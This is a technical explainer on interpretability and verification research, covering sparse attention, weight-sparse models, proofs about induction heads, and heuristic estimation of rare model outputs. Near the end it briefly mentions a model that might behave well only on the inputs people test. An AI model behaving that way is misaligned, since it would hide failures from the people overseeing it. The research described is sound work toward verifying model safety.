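Sparse weights limit what each component can read and write, but an attention head can still draw on every earlier position. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead fine-tuned existing models to use few of these connections. They multiplied each attention weight by a gate g_ij:

A_ij = g_ij · softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_head)

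The gate is open (1) with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and closed (0) otherwise, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to a target. The procedure puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the target, and more on closing gates when it is below.

GPT-2 small ended up using 0.22 per cent of its attention connections, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 for the original. OLMo-7B used 0.44 per cent, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. Circuits that explained 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. When GPT-2 copied a string of letters, its remaining heads showed the attention pattern typical of induction heads.

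By a rough calculation, this greatly reduces the number of paths. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, so 0.22 per cent is fewer than ten connections per head in a whole text. With twelve heads, each position receives about one or two connections per layer. If the connections are evenly spread, between 2^12 = 4,096 and 3^12 = 531,441 paths lead to a position after twelve layers. The dense model has 13^12, or 23 trillion, without counting the different positions a path can pass through. The number still grows exponentially with depth, but each layer multiplies it by two or three instead of 13.

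Exact zeros would also strengthen a certificate for an induction head. In the earlier example, the previous-token head had a leakage of 0.3, so the right position was guaranteed to score only 2.4 higher than the others, which proved that it received at least 0.55 of the attention. If gates blocked the leaked part, the false matches would score 0, the guaranteed gap would be 4.2, and the proven share of attention would rise to 0.88.

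But which gates are open depends on the text, so a proof would have to show that the right ones stay closed on every text. It would also need a fixed rule for closing gates, because Draye and colleagues choose which ones to close at random. With sparse weights, by contrast, the missing connections are the same for every text.

### Costs, and whether the findings carry over

The main objection to weight-sparse models is the amount of compute they need. Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models. Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a limitation. Sparse attention needs much less compute because it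 starts from a trained model, and it loses little performance, but it leaves the MLPs dense.

Some model designs already in use are sparse. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, run only some of their parts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 600 billion parameters, but Gross expects a proof about it to be about as long as a proof about a model with 40 billion.

Weight-sparse models might help explain ordinary models even if they can't replace them. In one case, Gao and colleagues found that their sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The full sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

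They also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards the pair for predicting well when a computation switches from one model to the other partway through. When they changed a signal for a double quote into one for a single quote in the sparse model and translated the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test with a different signal had a weaker effect. These two results, both in four-layer models, show that some signals in the two models correspond, but not that the dense model computes them in the same way.

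Ordinary models may need less simplification than this work assumes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the computations of ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using MLP neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. This result is more useful for describing a circuit than for proving something about it.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Leo Gao's 2025 forum post about the paper, asked how the approach would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that complex behaviour could produce enormous circuits or have no simple description. They propose training bridged sparse models only on narrow but important topics, such as deception or refusals, which would take less compute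 than explaining everything a model does.

Restricting such models to high-stakes uses would make their drawbacks easier to justify, but Gross would usually go further. He suggested to Filan that a general model should write a smaller, more predictable program for the critical task, which would be easier to prove things about. If a neural network has to do the job, he would simplify it, work out its principles and have an AI write a new version that follows them. Filan objected that aviation still relies on pilots and air traffic controllers, apparently because nobody can write programs that do their jobs as well. Gross conceded that some critical tasks may need complicated systems, along with other systems that can analyze them well enough to explain why they are safe.

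## Estimating average behaviour instead of bounding the worst case

Someone making a best-guess estimate can assume that small errors cancel, which a proof doesn't allow even in a simplified model. This gives up certainty but might avoid the exponential growth of worst-case error bounds. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, has been developing such estimates since at least 2022, and Gross suggests combining them with proofs.

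### Independent until someone finds a connection

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, E[XY] ≈ E[X]E[Y]. We revise the estimate if we later learn of a connection.

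For example, a random number below N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. For x and x + 1, assuming independence gives the same first estimate, which is badly wrong because one of the two numbers is always even.

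A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess based on those arguments. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, but know of no estimator with all six. Their best attempt often returns probabilities outside 0 to 1.

Even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the first guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1. Anyone who can choose which arguments the estimator is given can therefore skew its estimate.

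### Two layers with numbers

The simplest approach for a neural network is to pass averages from layer to layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic versions. Mean propagation tracks the mean of each neuron and a single average variance, and treats the neurons as independent. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together. Both treat the input to every neuron as Gaussian.

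Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Covariance propagation then works out the outputs y₁ and y₂ of the two ReLUs:

1. The mean of each output is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.
2. The average square is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341.
3. The covariance is approximately 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. Each ½ is the average slope of a ReLU, which is 1 half the time and 0 the other half.

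A neuron in the next layer receives y₁ − y₂. This has mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If it were Gaussian, the average output of that neuron's ReLU would be √0.382 × 0.399 ≈ 0.246. In this small example, one can also compute the true average:

| Method | Variance of y₁ − y₂ | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.382 | 0.246 |
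| Exact covariance, but still assuming a Gaussian | 0.322 | 0.227 |
| True value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Covariance propagation introduces two errors here. Step 3 keeps only the first term of a series, which gives a covariance of 0.15 instead of 0.18. The Gaussian assumption causes the larger error. In about 35 per cent of cases, both z₁ and z₂ are negative and y₁ − y₂ is exactly zero, but a Gaussian variable is almost never exactly zero. The assumption is more accurate in wide layers, because a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian.

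To reduce these errors, Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how the neurons' joint distribution departs from a Gaussian. Means are first-order cumulants, and variances and covariances are second-order cumulants.

### Cost and error as layers are added

Covariance propagation multiplies the covariance matrix by each layer's weights twice. In a network of width n, this takes about 2n³ multiplications per layer, as much as running the network on 2n inputs (512 at width 256). The total computation grows linearly with depth. Wu and colleagues also have a version that tracks cumulants of order 3 or more with about n times less computation, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the depth.

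The error also grows with depth, though apparently not exponentially. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L layers and cumulants up to order K, the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, and their measurements roughly agree for deep networks. Going from 12 to 24 layers would then multiply this limit by 4 for K = 2 and by 8 for K = 3, while a worst-case bound that doubles at each layer would grow by a factor of 4,096.

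The conjecture concerns networks with random weights. Such networks contain no circuits, so they are the easiest case for an assumption of independence.

### How the estimates compare with sampling

The usual way to estimate an average is to run the network on random inputs. Wu and colleagues compared this with their method on MLPs with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths of up to 256, using random weights and Gaussian inputs. They found the true averages by running about 17 billion samples. At width 256 and equal compute, the results were:

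| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | mean squared error about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Sampling has the advantage that its error doesn't grow with depth. Wu and colleagues proved that their method outperforms sampling at any fixed depth if the network is wide enough and the required error small enough, but the proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In narrow networks the method did poorly, and tracking more cumulants sometimes made it worse. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

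The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3 in networks with four hidden layers, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30 per cent even for events with a probability of about one in 570,000.

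### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models that do have attention. They estimated how often trained transformers with one, two and four layers would make a given token their top prediction on randomly generated text. The tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times.

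One of their methods uses the presumption of independence, but only at the end of the model. It records the vector just before the unembedding for each sampled text and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It treats these parts as independent and combines the first part from each text with the second part from every text. With 65,536 texts, this produces about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them for which the chosen token has the highest logit.

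This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. The scores therefore don't show how well the methods would do without such tokens.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Suppose a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and b = a². The two are uncorrelated. If they were also independent, the chance that a is 0 and b is 1 would be 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, but b is always 0 when a is 0.

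The closest thing to an induction task was a set of prompts such as "A for American R for Return", in which the initials spell ARCTHEORY and the prompt ends with a random letter followed by "for". Eight of the 26 letters appear earlier in the prompt, so an induction head that matches the last two tokens could sometimes supply a word. But the experiment measured how often particular words were the model's top prediction, and did not test an induction circuit.

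According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved from language models to simpler models, such as random MLPs. None of these works passes means and covariances through an attention layer. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* lists random transformers as an open question.

Trained weights are a harder problem. According to the same post, cumulant propagation probably won't work even for a two-layer MLP in which only the second layer has been trained, because the method drops high-order cumulants, and training can make those the most important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a mathematical proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step, which would cover trained networks, is still missing.

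### Proving the structured part and estimating the rest

Gross described to Filan a compromise in which one proves what one can about the structured parts of a network, then uses sampling or an assumption of randomness for the rest. He stressed that this is his own view of heuristic arguments, not the Alignment Research Center's. In the largest-number model, for example, a proof could handle the rank-one part of the attention scores exactly. A low-compute estimate of the remaining noise could then come much closer to its true size than the worst-case bound that needed the least compute did.

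Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the product of the noise matrices. If they are all small, the rest are probably small too. This doesn't require assuming that the weights are random, because the randomness comes from choosing which entries to check. Causal scrubbing likewise uses random samples to judge what an explanation leaves out. Gross liked the idea and said he was looking for someone to work on it.

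Such a check can easily miss rare exceptions. If one of the 4,096 entries in a 64-by-64 table is large, a random sample of 50 entries misses it about 99 per cent of the time. Missing it hardly matters for average accuracy, but matters a great deal if the entry belongs to a token that causes a serious failure.

Another difficulty, which Gross raised, is that different paths through a network share weight matrices. Someone who estimates each path separately and combines the results has to decide whether to treat the errors in those estimates as independent. Gross thought a naive approach might still work, but he hadn't gone through the details.

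In a rough calculation for the earlier two-layer model with twelve heads per layer, the 168 attention-score terms outside the induction account can together reduce the right position's lead by at most 2.6, which allows about 0.016 each in a worst-case proof. If the terms were independent and as likely to help as to hurt, their sum would typically be about 13 times as large as a single term. Each term could then have a standard deviation of 0.067, and a total of 2.6 would still be three standard deviations of the sum from zero.

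But each term combines one of 13 paths on the query side with one of 13 on the key side, so the terms come in groups of 13 that share a query-side path. If the errors within each group rose and fell together, the allowance would drop to about 0.018, hardly more than in the worst case. The errors within a group are probably partly correlated, but a mixed proof would need evidence of how strongly.

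Even if the contributions of separate paths were fully independent, the typical size of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of paths, which is still exponential in the number of layers. Covariance propagation avoids listing the paths because it adds them up at each layer, as the model does.

### When the missing connection is the circuit

The induction circuit depends on a match that the presumption of independence would miss. In random text with 50 equally common tokens, an estimator that treated the current token and the token before the attended position as independent would estimate that they match 2 per cent of the time. With a good induction head, they almost always match if the current token has occurred before.

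Tracking covariances wouldn't necessarily reveal an induction head's attention pattern. In random text, whether the current token is A is uncorrelated with whether the token before a fixed earlier position is A. By symmetry, the head's attention to that position is uncorrelated with either fact alone. The attention depends on both facts together, so the connection first appears in a third-order cumulant. Recording each position's preceding token and copying the next token add further dependencies of this kind.

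The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator an explanation of such structure. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that for every type of network there is an estimator which, given a suitable explanation, is at least as accurate as sampling with the same compute. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people needn't be able to understand it. For an induction head, it would presumably have to include the matching table in some form, so the circuit would still have to be found.

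The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal overview, proposes collecting this information by watching a network during training, since it might be hidden in the finished weights. The overview acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find good small examples.

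### Rare failures, and the comparison with sampling again

An average can also hide a failure that an adversary could find. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the probability of failure over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use. If the inputs are random texts of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50, each possible text has a probability of about 10^−17. The estimate would have to be accurate at that scale to detect a single failing text, whereas a proof that covered every text would rule the failure out.

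Sampling has the same weakness, usually in a worse form. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the resulting probability of 10^−18 by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knows the conditions can estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Importance sampling can help with rare events, but it has to find inputs that cause them. Wu and Hilton point out that this is infeasible if the model computes a cryptographic hash, although the probability of any particular output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

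Sampling can also estimate what a network does without explaining why. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, sampling would suggest that it nearly always outputs 1. An estimator of the kind the Alignment Research Center wants would count those 100 results but keep its default guess for all other inputs until it was given an argument about them. This caution is useful if a model might behave well only on the inputs someone tests, but without the right argument the estimate can be far off even when the one from sampling is right.

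For ordinary averages, sampling still has the advantage that its likely error is known whatever the network's weights are, provided the samples come from the stated distribution and the score has a limited range. The error of a heuristic estimate depends on whether it has missed a connection, which can't be determined from the estimate itself.
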